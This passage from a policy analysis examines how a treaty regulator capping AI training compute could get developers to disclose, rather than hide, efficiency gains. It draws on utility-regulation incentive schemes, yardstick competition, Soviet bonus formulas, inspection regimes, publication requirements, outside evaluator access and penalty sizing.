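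Governments might still prefer concealment to a veto, because the other side can see a veto and ask what it is meant to protect. Scher and colleagues expect similar suspicion about hardware, with each country assuming the other is hiding chips.

#### Reporting the other side

A government that discovers a rival country's hidden gain also has mixed incentives about reporting it. The draft requires any country that finds a run above the thresholds to report it, but an efficiency gain makes a run more productive without making it larger. Under a common cap, reporting the gain would also reduce the compute available to the government's own developers, and might reveal how its intelligence service learned of the gain.

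If the service had also obtained the method, the government could pass it to its own developers and say nothing. Both countries' developers would then have 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP, three times the permitted level, as in the last row of the table, and neither government would want to complain. A country that joined the treaty out of fear of dangerous models would have a reason not to do this, but it would have to trust the other country not to do it either.

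Separate national caps would make governments much more eager to report each other. An accusation could lower the other country's limit without affecting the accuser's, so each government would have a reason to exaggerate foreign gains and understate its own. The technical body would need its own evidence to settle these disputes.

Governments can also favour their own companies when they choose what to measure. In the talks that led to the Montreal Protocol, each side wanted a rule that would mainly require changes from the other. The United States and its allies first proposed a ban on CFCs in most spray cans, which they had already largely adopted. The European Community proposed a limit on production capacity like the one it already had, which left its producers plenty of room to grow.

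How to count distillation could cause a similar dispute under a compute cap. If American officials are right about how much Chinese developers distil from American models, counting the larger model's training compute would put more Chinese models over the cap, while ignoring it would make Chinese training look more efficient. Washington would have a commercial reason to support counting it and Beijing would have one to oppose doing so, regardless of which rule measured efficiency more accurately.

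## Which rules would make disclosure worth a developer's while?

In the base example, hiding a threefold efficiency gain is worth $220 million to a developer and costs it $150 million, so a regulator that wants the gain disclosed has to make disclosure at least $70 million more attractive relative to hiding. The regulator could offer cash, but most of the available designs instead let a developer that reports a gain keep some of the extra effective compute. That compute provides the capability the cap was meant to prevent, so the regulator gives up some safety in exchange for disclosure.

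### A schedule fixed in advance

A regulator could publish the cap for each of the next ten years on the day the treaty takes effect, then lower it on schedule whatever developers report. Pass-through would be zero, so a developer that disclosed a threefold gain would lose no compute and would earn its $100 million of advertising value. Neither Scher and colleagues nor Keep the Future Human proposes such a schedule.

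The Australian Energy Regulator, which decides how much revenue electricity networks may collect, uses a mild version. According to its *Review of incentive schemes for networks* (2023), the regulator assumes networks will become 0.5% more productive each year in their operating spending, and a network earns a reward only by doing better than that. If the true rate were 1%, customers would be paying about 2.5% too much for those costs after five years.

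Errors in a compute schedule would be far larger, because estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency differ so much. If the schedule assumes threefold yearly gains and actual gains are tenfold, the permitted effective compute grows about elevenfold in two years. If it assumes tenfold gains and actual gains are threefold, permitted effective compute falls by 91% in two years. A cautious regulator would prefer the second mistake. But developers would then lobby for a slower schedule on the grounds that progress had disappointed, and they would again have an incentive to conceal gains, because every hidden gain would strengthen their case.

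Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A fixed schedule can't adjust to such jumps. It also lets developers keep any efficiency gains they find, so they would probably put more effort into efficiency research than under a ratchet, and the true rate of progress would rise.

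A regulator might compromise by fixing the cap for several years and then resetting it. British energy regulation works this way. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) sets the terms for gas networks and electricity transmission from April 2026 to March 2031. But developers have more reason to hide gains as the reset approaches. Suppose a compute regulator resets the cap every five years to offset all the gains it knows about, and takes a year to detect a hidden one. A developer that finds a gain two years into the period has no reason to hide it, because the regulator will detect it before the reset. But if the developer finds the same gain six months before the reset, it can keep the gain for another five years by staying silent, which is worth about $1.1 billion before discounting.

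### Letting the developer keep a gain for a while

A retention period avoids this cliff. The developer reports a gain and keeps the old cap for a set time before the regulator lowers it. A developer that hides the gain loses the benefit once the regulator detects it, so hiding prolongs the benefit only by the detection lag minus the retention period. In the base example, hiding is worth $220 million × (1 − R), where R is the retention period in years. This falls below $150 million when R reaches 0.32, or just under four months.

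Other cases from the earlier examples need longer periods:

| Case | Shortest retention period that makes disclosure pay |
|---|---|
| Base case | 3.8 months |
| Tenfold gain | 8.1 months |
| One log unit worth $1 billion a year | 10.4 months |
| Gain used only in-house, with a three-year detection lag | 15.5 months |

The retention period has to start when the developer first uses the gain. If it started with the report, a developer could hide the gain, report it just before the regulator was likely to find it, and still get the full retention period.

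On average, a short retention period loosens the cap only slightly. If training becomes three times as efficient each year and every cut to the cap comes four months late, permitted effective compute runs about 1.4 times too high, or 2.2 times at a tenfold yearly rate. The main danger is that a developer could finish a large run before the cap falls. Training a new model takes about three months, so a four-month period is long enough for one run with 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP, and the developer keeps the finished model afterward. A two-month period would prevent that run but would be worth almost nothing to the developer. The decision rule is misleading here because it spreads the value of a gain evenly over time, while the developer wants enough time to finish one large run.

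### How retention has worked for electricity and gas

The current retention rule for Australian networks dates from 2013. A network that cuts its operating costs below the regulator's forecast keeps the saving for six years, whichever year it makes the cut. AER explains that without this rule, a network would keep a saving only until the next five-year period began, so it would have little reason to cut costs late in a period and might wait for the next one.

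If the saving would otherwise last for ever, the network's share of its total value is

1 − 1/(1 + r)^6

where r is the yearly discount rate. At 6% the network keeps about 30%, and at 3.8% it keeps 20%. The AER put the share at roughly 30% in 2013 and 20% by 2020, and attributes the fall to changes in the rates of return it allows. An AI developer that discounted the future at 50% a year would get the same 20% share from a period of only six and a half months.

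AER judges that the scheme has worked. Operating costs per customer in electricity distribution fell from A$412 in 2011–12 to A$287 in 2020–21, a drop of 30% after inflation. A single company's rewards can be large. AER's *Attachment 8* (2023) records that Ausgrid, a distributor in New South Wales, included A$398.3 million of carried-over rewards in its revenue proposal for 2024 to 2029. Across the industry, this scheme and two others together raised revenues by up to 2% over five years, or A$1.2 billion.

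The evidence is a weak before-and-after comparison, because the AER began comparing networks' costs with one another's in the same year that it introduced the current scheme, and it had no networks outside the scheme to compare with. The AEC, an industry body for generators and retailers, complained in its *Submission to AER review of incentive schemes draft decision* (2023) that the regulator had offered limited evidence for its views. The think tank IEEFA estimates that the networks made excess profits of about A$1.2 billion a year between 2014 and 2022. A panel that advises the AER on consumers' interests suspects that networks earn some of their rewards by overstating what they will need to spend and then counting the difference as savings.

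British regulators let companies keep a share of each saving, currently 39% in gas transmission and 50% in gas distribution (Oxera, 2025). The 50% share corresponds roughly to a pass-through of one half, which was enough to make disclosure worthwhile in the base example. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018), an early assessment of this system, had at most four years of data and called its findings provisional. It also described price control as a "repeated game" whose effects would not fully appear in the first round.

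A compute regulator should borrow from these schemes carefully. A network company's spending appears in its accounts whether or not its managers want the regulator to see it, so the schemes reward cutting costs more than disclosing how far costs could be cut. Six years would also be far too long in AI. If training efficiency tripled every year, a cap that lagged six years behind would permit 729 times the intended effective compute.

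The AER trusts retention less for capital spending, because large projects are irregular and past spending is a poor guide to future needs. Efficiency gains in AI resemble those projects more than they resemble the yearly cost of trimming trees around power lines.

### A cap set by other developers' results

A regulator could also set a developer's cap without using that developer's own report. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed this approach for monopolies that have little reason to cut their costs. The regulator bases the price each firm may charge on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. A firm that cuts its costs then keeps the whole saving, because its own costs don't affect its price. In Shleifer's model, every firm cuts costs to the level that is best for society.

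If Shleifer's scheme were applied to compute, each developer's cap would depend on how efficient the others were. Suppose two developers start with caps of 10^25 FLOP and one discloses a threefold gain. Pass-through on its own report is zero, so its cap stays the same and it can train a model with 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP. Its rival's cap falls to 3.3 × 10^24, which gives the discoverer a ninefold lead. The discoverer would therefore have a reason to exaggerate its gain. Shleifer's firms have no such reason, because his regulator sees their true costs.

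The longer other developers take to catch up, the greater the safety risk. Once every developer has the method and reports it, all the caps are set correctly. Until then, the most efficient developer, which is also the most likely to build something dangerous, trains above the intended limit.

The common cap based on average efficiency lies in between, because it divides the effect of each report by the number of developers. Only a few companies train frontier models, so averaging would protect each of them less than it would each of several dozen water companies.

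#### Collusion

Shleifer warned that firms could defeat a yardstick by colluding. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) tested how easily this happens. Students at Tilburg University played in pairs for 50 rounds, each running a monopoly in a separate market. In every round they chose a cost level between 0 and 25. High costs brought a private benefit, like the easy life of a manager who doesn't have to economise. Each player's price was capped at the other player's cost in 16 pairs and at the average of the two costs in the other 13.

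| | Price limit set by the other's cost | Price limit set by the average |
|---|---|---|
| Cost level predicted without collusion (4 is best for society) | 4 | 13.1 |
| Payoff to each player without collusion | 144 | 353 |
| Payoff to each if both collude at a cost of 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Payoff from betraying a colluding partner | 544 | 441 |
| Average number of rounds with perfect collusion | 27.3 | 11.3 |
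| Welfare achieved, as a share of the maximum | 76% | 88% |

The rule that works better in theory did worse in practice. Players under it would have earned so little by competing that they had much more to gain from colluding. A standard measure of this temptation is the highest discount rate at which players who would punish a betrayal by never cooperating again can keep collusion going:

r = (C − N) / (D − C)

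C is the payoff from colluding, N is the payoff without collusion, and D is the payoff from betrayal. In the experiment, r was 1.78 per round under the first rule and 1.14 under the second.

The same formula applies to AI developers. Suppose two developers each find a threefold gain every year, and each one's cap depends on the other's report. As before, each nets $170 million if both stay silent and $100 million if both report. A developer that reports while the other stays silent gets $320 million. This gives r = 70/150, so the two could sustain silence if they discount the future at less than about 47% a year. Under a common cap based on the average, a developer that breaks the silence gets only $210 million and r rises to 1.75, so silence is easier to sustain. The ranking was the opposite in the experiment because the students did much better under averaging when they reported fully,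 whereas these developers do equally well under either rule. A regulator would therefore need to work out the payoffs in its own case before choosing a yardstick.

Adding developers might not prevent collusion. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) finds that a larger number of equal firms can make collusion easier when the price depends on an average, and that the effect was stronger in the laboratory than in theory. Chong and Huet's *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (2006) offers a more promising remedy. It finds that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. A compute regulator could offer a retention period only to the first developer that reports a given gain, much as the European Commission spared Daimler a fine for revealing the diesel cartel.

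#### Comparing unlike companies

Yardsticks also depend on the companies being comparable. Ofwat, the English water regulator, adjusted its cost benchmarks by £3.9 billion in its latest price review, compared with £0.3 billion in the one before, according to its *Response to Common issues on expenditure allowances* (2025). Five companies still disputed the result, and two of them wanted the benchmarks themselves changed, for instance to reflect the layout of their pipes. Because of such differences, AER overrides a network's own costs only when the network is less than 75% as efficient as the best one. AI developers can differ far more than these companies do, and one that trains mainly on code would object, with some justification, to a cap based on the results of one that trains on a broader mix of data.

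#### A penalty for being the odd one out

In *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003) compare two firms' cost reports in a way that in theory removes the ratchet effect, even if the regulator can't commit to ignoring what it learns. They assume each firm is more likely to be efficient if the other is. A firm that reports high costs pays a penalty if its rival reports low costs, and gets a bonus if its rival also reports high costs.

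Suppose that 70% of the time, two AI developers either both have an efficiency gain or both lack one. A developer that reports no gain pays $122.5 million if its rival reports one and receives $52.5 million if the rival doesn't. An honest developer with no gain to report breaks even on average. A developer that hides a gain expects to lose $70 million, because its rival probably has a gain too. That loss exactly cancels the profit from hiding in the base example. The regulator then lowers the cap in full and gives up no safety.

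The penalties must be very large if the developers' results are only loosely related. If their positions match 55% of the time, the penalty has to be $385 million. An honest developer would sometimes have to pay it just because a rival had made a discovery, and a startup might not have the money. The scheme also pays both developers $52.5 million if they agree to report nothing.

Economists usually object that such a scheme doesn't reward firms for becoming efficient. Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, shows that yardsticks may discourage worthwhile investment for this reason. A compute regulator might not mind, since less research into efficiency would keep its cap effective for longer.

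### The Soviet bonus for honest forecasts

Soviet planners tried another approach from 1971. They let each enterprise choose its own target, and paid a bonus designed to make an honest forecast the most profitable one. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, a paper from 1976, set out how it worked. The planner first proposes a target ȳ and a bonus B̄ for meeting it. The enterprise then announces its own target ŷ, which changes the planned bonus to

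B̂ = B̄ + β(ŷ − ȳ)

When the enterprise has produced its actual output y, it receives

B̂ + α(y − ŷ) if it met or beat its target, or B̂ − γ(ŷ − y) if it fell short

with 0 < α < β < γ. An extra unit is therefore worth most if the enterprise promised it in advance. Producing it as a surprise earns less, and promising it without delivering costs more than the promise earned.

A compute regulator could ask developers to forecast how much they will cut the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. Suppose it proposes a 40% cut with a $20 million bonus, and sets β at $1 million per percentage point, α at $0.5 million and γ at $1.5 million. A developer privately expects a 60% cut, a 2.5-fold gain.

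| Forecast | Result | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | $30 million |
| 60% | 60% | $40 million |
| 70% | 60% | $35 million |

The developer does best by forecasting honestly. If it is unsure of its result, its best forecast is the one it has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of reaching. With these figures that chance is one half, so the regulator gets the developer's median estimate.

All this holds only if the forecast has no later consequences. Weitzman leaves such consequences out of his mathematics and says that the ratchet effect remains, though the reform weakened it by fixing the terms for five years at a time.

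A ratcheting cap fully restores the incentive to conceal. If the developer forecasts and demonstrates a 40% cut while keeping the rest of its gain secret, it loses $20 million of bonus. But the regulator then lowers the cap by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.5, and at the base value of $200 million a year per log unit, that difference is worth about $81 million to the developer in one year. Leaving advertising and penalties aside, the regulator would have to raise β from $1 million to more than $4 million per point to make honesty more profitable again, and it would then be spending public money to reward research that makes its cap less effective. Making α negative to discourage surprises wouldn't help, because a developer that beat its forecast would conceal the excess.

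Miller and Murrell, in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, raise a problem of fairness. If planners want an efficient outcome, only one bonus formula works, and it also determines how much each manager earns. If the planners also care about how those earnings are distributed, no optimal formula exists. A compute regulator would probably end up paying the largest bonuses to the companies that were already furthest ahead.

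Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, tried a scheme similar to the Soviet formula, letting network companies choose between an ambitious spending forecast with a large share of any savings and an easier forecast with a smaller share. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) declined to copy it, arguing that such a menu works only as well as the regulator's own first forecast and noting that Ofgem had abandoned it. For electricity distribution, Ofgem instead let companies keep 50% of savings on costs it could estimate with confidence and 15% on the rest. A compute regulator could likewise offer a longer retention period for gains it can confirm by repeating a small training run and a short one for gains it cannot check.

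### Telling the regulator in confidence

Confidential reporting does not change pass-through, but it protects the developer's lead, which under a common cap depends only on keeping the method from rivals. If half of the gain's value comes from that lead, confidential reporting makes disclosure worthwhile in the base example, provided the channel is secure. Keeping the method confidential has almost no downside for safety, since the cap still falls by the full amount and the method spreads more slowly.

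Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks, as a precedent for protecting commercial secrets. But their draft would also send every report, unfiltered, to both the US and Chinese governments, so no developer could keep its method from the other government.

A sudden cut in the cap could alert rivals to a discovery, so a regulator could change the cap only once a quarter and base each change on all the reports it has received. This would delay the average cut by about six weeks. It would work poorly if only one developer had anything to report.

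### Can the regulator keep its promise?

Fixed schedules and retention periods depend on the regulator knowing about a gain and leaving the cap alone for a while. Economic models of the ratchet effect assume that regulators can't credibly promise to leave it alone, but utility regulators have kept such promises in part. In its 2023 review, the AER kept the six-year rule for operating savings, although consumer groups had questioned the size of the payments, but cut the networks' share of large capital savings. A network used to keep 30% of all its capital savings. It now keeps only 20% of any saving beyond a tenth of the forecast, and still bears 30% of every overspend. *Incentive regulation of electricity and gas* (Jamasb, 2020) describes similar changes in Britain, where Ofgem lowered the companies' shares and added a mechanism that adjusts unusual returns. According to Oxera, Ofgem has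 kept that mechanism for the period to 2031.

Those regulators were under pressure because customers were paying too much. A compute regulator that had just learned of a tenfold efficiency gain would be under pressure because somebody might be about to train a catastrophically dangerous model. It would be wrong for the regulator to wait eight months, and developers know that. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General's emergency power to lower the cap would be an unwritten exception to any promised retention period. Weitzman noted that Soviet planners had a similar exception, in vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations.

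In the base example, if a developer thinks the regulator is as likely as not to cancel its retention period on the first day, the developer needs a promise of nearly eight months instead of four. The chance of cancellation presumably rises with the size of the gain, so the promise is believable for a 1.5-fold gain, which the developer would have disclosed anyway, and least believable for the gains a regulator most needs to know about.

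A promise of money is easier to keep, because paying doesn't endanger anyone. The regulator could reserve the right to lower the cap immediately and owe the developer a fixed sum if it did. The sum would have to exceed $70 million in the base example, about $310 million for a tenfold gain, and about $950 million if a log unit is worth $1 billion a year. Scher and colleagues mention that the US government might compensate companies for taking control of their chips, so payment for lost compute would fit such a treaty. The payments could, however, turn the discovery of dangerous methods into a business. A regulator could limit this risk by paying a little less than the gain is worth to the developer and relying on advertising value and the fear of penalties to provide the rest of the incentive to disclose.

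The regulator could also limit what it learns about individual developers. Sobel shows that it can be optimal to limit the information a regulator receives. Developers might report to an independent auditor that passes on only the industry's average efficiency, so the regulator couldn't single anyone out. But then the regulator might not learn of a dangerous training run in time to stop it. If the auditor had to report dangerous gains, developers would again have a reason to hide them.

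### When the research itself is illegal

None of these rewards works well if finding the gain was a crime. The draft by Scher and colleagues divides the efficiency research it restricts into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. A developer that reports a gain from controlled research is complying with the rules, but reporting a gain from prohibited research means admitting to a crime, and the draft requires each country to set penalties severe enough to deter such work.

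The decision rule then needs another term. If D is the penalty that follows from the confession, the developer hides the gain when

v × s × ln(m) × L + D > A + pF

The developer can't advertise a discovery it was forbidden to make, so A drops to zero. With the other base figures unchanged, hiding protects $220 million plus D and costs only $50 million. Raising all penalties together may not help, because a developer that confesses is certain to be punished, while one that stays silent is punished only if it is caught. Unless the law punishes concealment much more heavily than the research, harsher penalties make silence more attractive.

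An amnesty would remove D, but the developer in this example would still be weighing a $220 million gain from concealment against an expected penalty of $50 million. The regulator would also have to raise that expected penalty above $220 million or pay more than $170 million for the report. It could hardly offer a retention period, since that would reward the developer by letting it use a method that the law forbids.

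An amnesty would probably do the most good if offered once, when the treaty begins. Leading developers already hold unpublished efficiency methods that they found legally. If they could declare these by a fixed date without explaining who knew what and when, the regulator could start with a more accurate cap. Developers would still have the usual incentive to hold some methods back, because declaring them would lower that cap.

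A permanent amnesty is riskier because a developer could carry out forbidden research, use the result in secret, and apply for forgiveness when an inspection seemed likely. To prevent this, the regulator would have to forgive only those who reported a method before using it. Few companies that had deliberately broken the ban would accept those terms, but a researcher who found a large gain by accident during permitted work might. Scher and colleagues provide for that case with a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries. However, the article that creates the channel doesn't explicitly exempt people who use it from the penalties it lists, and a company's lawyers would want that protection in writing before anyone reported a discovery.

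## Which rules would make a hidden gain easier to find?

A regulator's promises of extra compute are least believable for the largest gains, so it would also need ways to find gains that developers don't report. A shorter detection lag makes hiding a gain less valuable, and proof that the developer knew about the gain raises the expected penalty. In the base example, if the lag were less than five and a half months, hiding a threefold gain would protect less than the $100 million that advertising is worth, so the gain wouldn't be worth hiding even without a penalty. For a tenfold gain, the lag would have to be less than about eleven weeks.

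### What inspectors would see before a run

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors' best opportunity to find a hidden gain comes before training begins. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must submit its training code, its data and an estimate of how many operations the run will use. The treaty's technical body can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access. The developer must also report any changes it makes during training and hand over copies of the model, finished or unfinished, on request.

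A developer that wanted to use a hidden method in a large run would therefore have to show it to an inspector. But the inspector could learn from the code only what the method does, not how much compute it saves. Magic attributes its gain to tens of changes, and an inspector could read all of them without guessing that together they cut the compute needed by a factor of fifty.

To look for a hidden gain, the regulator could train two small models with the same number of operations, one using the developer's code and data and the other using a standard recipe, and compare the results. At MIRI's rough price, two runs of 10^21 FLOP would cost about $2,000. The draft already lets inspectors rerun a developer's declared work, but only to check that the declaration was accurate. Small tests can mislead because some methods, such as the Transformer, reduce compute by a much larger percentage in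 large runs than in small ones. A regulator would need a series of runs of increasing size, as Magic used, and would still have to extrapolate.

A run above 10^22 FLOP may use only the model designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data on the approved list. An inspector who finds an unlisted technique can stop the run without knowing how much compute the technique saves. A developer gains little by hiding a new technique, because it can't use it in a large run without asking for approval. But the list does little to expose better use of approved techniques. Two developers can filter their data with the same approved method and end up with data of very different quality. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data saved more compute than better model designs.

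Requiring approval from both American and Chinese inspectors produces no new evidence, but each side has a reason to examine the other's developers closely.

If the inspectors miss a gain, tests of the finished model may still reveal it. The technical body can require such tests and use the results to decide whether to lower the threshold. If training takes three months and the tests follow immediately, hiding a threefold gain is worth only $55 million. The tests would show that a model was unexpectedly good, but not why. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting can make even an old model perform much better. The regulator would therefore need to retest older models in the same way before concluding that training had become more efficient.

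None of these checks would find a gain that a developer has not yet used, but interviews might. American and Chinese officials would interview people who work, or used to work, on or near restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development, so the number of interviews would be manageable. However, a researcher's own government may supervise the interview, and the researcher is unlikely to mention the gain if that government also wants to protect it.

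| Measure | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of code and data | The method, before training starts | How much compute the method saves |
| List of approved techniques | Any unlisted technique | Better use of listed techniques |
| Monitoring of chips | More operations than the developer declared | Any gain in efficiency |
| Tests of finished models | A model that is too good for its compute | The cause, and any gain not yet used |
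| Interviews | Unused gains and current research | Anything researchers won't discuss |
| Whistleblowing | What managers knew and when | Gains that very few people know about |

The draft also allows up to 20 surprise inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But every member of the Executive Council must agree to an inspection, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory.

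### Below the monitoring line

A developer can train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting it to the technical body or asking for approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on 16 H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. That assumes the chips run at their full rated speed, and at a third of that speed the run would take about three weeks. Groups of chips up to this size may also stay outside the monitored data centres.

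Much efficiency research, including the experiments that introduced the Transformer, needs far less compute than this. So the regulator would often first see a method when a developer wanted to use it in a larger run, perhaps long after the developer discovered it.

This delay would do little harm as long as small runs produced only weak models. With a threefold gain, a run just below the monitoring line provides 3 × 10^22 FLOP of effective compute, far below the 10^24 that the draft prohibits. With a fiftyfold gain like the one Magic reports, it provides 5 × 10^23, and with a hundredfold gain it reaches the prohibited level. The regulator would have to lower the monitoring line along with the cap, which would bring smaller and smaller groups of chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues warn that if training keeps becoming three times as efficient each year, ordinary consumer computers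 will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

They would therefore restrict efficiency research itself, however little compute it uses. Under this rule, a small experiment can be illegal even though nobody inspects it. The regulator would learn about it mainly from interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

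### Making the research public

A regulator would not have to search for secret methods if developers had to publish them. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed such a requirement in its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario's aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. In it, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit, then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that existing companies would still train the models. Plan A doesn't include a ratcheting compute cap, but a regulator could combine one with its publication requirement.

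The plan calls this rule "total research transparency". Everyone could see nearly anything that one AI researcher could see, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the AI evaluation group METR. That would include training code, model designs and the curves that show how performance improves with compute. Anyone could also run the experiments that a company's own researchers can run. Model weights and customer data would stay secret.

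If a developer had to publish those curves, the regulator could learn of a threefold gain almost as soon as the developer did, and hiding the gain would then be worth almost nothing. The regulator also wouldn't need rivals to report one another, which they might be reluctant to do under a common cap. But the plan keeps a significant part of the training data secret, so outsiders might see that training had improved without knowing how much of the improvement came from data.

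#### How the plan tries to slow the spread

Openness makes an efficient method available to everyone, including anyone training a model in secret. The plan tries to limit this problem partly by making companies less interested in finding such methods, since a discoverer gets little advantage from a method that competitors can copy immediately. When a reader pointed out that companies would then invest less in research, AI Futures Project replied that this was "a feature, not a bug".

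The two governments would also agree to ban methods they considered too dangerous. They would encourage companies to improve their models mainly by using more compute, and to look for methods that work only at large scale and so would be little use to a small secret project. Controls on chips would limit how much such a project could do with any method it copied. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

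A fictional episode in *AI 2040* shows how its authors expect this to work. Researchers find a promising way to make an AI system that keeps learning while people use it. Companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice and argue in public about whether the economic benefits justify the danger. This outcome depends on people quickly recognising the discovery's importance.

#### Objections and replies

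Readers of the plan questioned whether publication would discourage efficiency research. One argued that a company would still profit from being the first to use a method. Another reported that a podcast host had told Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, that openness could attract researchers to the work because they like to publish. According to this reader, Dean found the objection compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, not openness alone. DeepSeek's founder made a similar point about openness attracting engineers.

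That puts a heavy burden on regulators. A critic in the discussion published with AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a paper too vague for others to reproduce its method. An American agency with 200 staff, already busy with unrelated complaints, takes months to respond, and by then other companies have copied the technique. The critic doubted that regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and preferred dismantling the chip supply chain because governments are better at controlling physical objects. AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but would give a secret project with 100,000 chips a larger advantage over everyone else.

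A vague paper would also be a problem under a ratcheting cap. If a rule requires developers to publish their methods, someone needs to check that the published methods produce the published results. Otherwise, a developer could still conceal part of a gain.

Another reader objected to any publication because it might reveal a learning method that could produce a dangerous AI system on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict communication among researchers, which is closer to the approach of Scher and colleagues. The project was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible, but warned that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Publication would also be hard to reverse if the agreement collapsed, because governments could go back to keeping new methods secret but could not take back the ones already published.

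AI Futures Project has not settled these questions either. Its *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the scenario, asks whether limits on algorithmic progress can work at all, and suggests limiting total compute if they can't. It also discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that, because Plan A lets companies build many more chips while restricting how they use them for research, they could use those chips to advance AI very quickly if the agreement broke down. Limiting total compute instead would reduce this danger, but the regulator would again have to worry about efficiency gains that make each operation more productive.

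### What outside evaluators can see now

No AI company opens its research to the public in this way, but some have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. METR's experience before these arrangements shows how little a company might otherwise reveal. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question had to relate obviously to that risk. Planned Obsolescence says that METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and that lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. The companies could also redact any information they had shared, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss all of it.

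Independent evaluators' access to AI developers improved in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

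Neither arrangement guarantees that evaluators will learn how efficiently the companies train their models. Even Anthropic's employees learn its "compute multipliers" only if they need them for their work, so evaluators with similar access may not see them. OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope and can study whether a model behaves safely without measuring how much compute its training saved. If they did measure it, OpenAI could treat the figure as confidential and remove it from the public report.

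A compute regulator could accept such redactions if the evaluators were allowed to give it the figure privately. Scher and colleagues note that every commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident inspectors from the government regulator. The AI evaluators do similar work, but they get access by agreement with the company. A regulator that depended on them would need a legal right to their findings, or companies could narrow the scope of the evaluations when they had something to hide.

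### How large would the penalty have to be?

In the base example, the expected penalty has to exceed $120 million. The required fine depends on the probability that the regulator both detects the gain and proves the developer concealed it. The advertising value is $100 million in every case in the table.

| Case | Fine needed at a 10% chance | Fine needed at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $1.2 billion | $240 million |
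| Pass-through of one half | $100 million | $20 million |
| Gain used only in-house, with a three-year detection lag | $1.6 billion | $330 million |
| Tenfold gain | $3.6 billion | $720 million |
| One log unit worth $1 billion a year | $10 billion | $2 billion |

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of global turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which gives a sense of whether such sums are realistic. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2026, the maximum would be just under $1 billion. In the base case, a fine of this size would be enough to deter concealment if the chance of a penalty were at least 12%. If one log unit were worth $1 billion a year, even a certain fine wouldn't be enough.

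Fines also stop working when they exceed what a company can pay. A startup facing a $1.2 billion fine may have no more to lose than one facing a $100 million fine, because either would bankrupt it. The regulator could instead forbid a guilty developer from training large models for a year. Suppose a developer may normally use 10^25 FLOP and the ban limits it to 10^22. It would lose 6.9 log units of compute, worth about $1.4 billion at the base value. At a 10% chance of a penalty, such a ban would be just enough to deter concealment of the threefold gain. The calculation is rough, because a log unit is unlikely to be worth the same amount over such a wide range. A government might also refuse to let a treaty body impose such a ban on its leading developer.

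Raising the chance of a penalty is better than relying on enormous fines, partly because a jury or tribunal may mistake a developer's honest underestimate of a new method for a lie. If an honest developer has a 2% chance of being wrongly convicted, a $1.2 billion fine costs it $24 million on average, while a $240 million fine costs it $4.8 million. Better records would make it easier both to catch lies and to avoid punishing honest mistakes. For example, the rules could require developers to keep records of the internal experiments they used to choose a training method, which would usually show how large a gain the developer expected when it filed its report.

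### Paying people to report

A whistleblower can provide evidence of intent that model tests can't. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues protects employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations. It bans retaliation, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a report, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The treaty's proponents mention cash rewards as an option but worry that people may see them as payment for betraying one's own country.

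Two American agencies already pay whistleblowers a share of the money their information helps collect. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30% when penalties exceed $1 million, and the Internal Revenue Service pays 15 to 30% in its larger cases.

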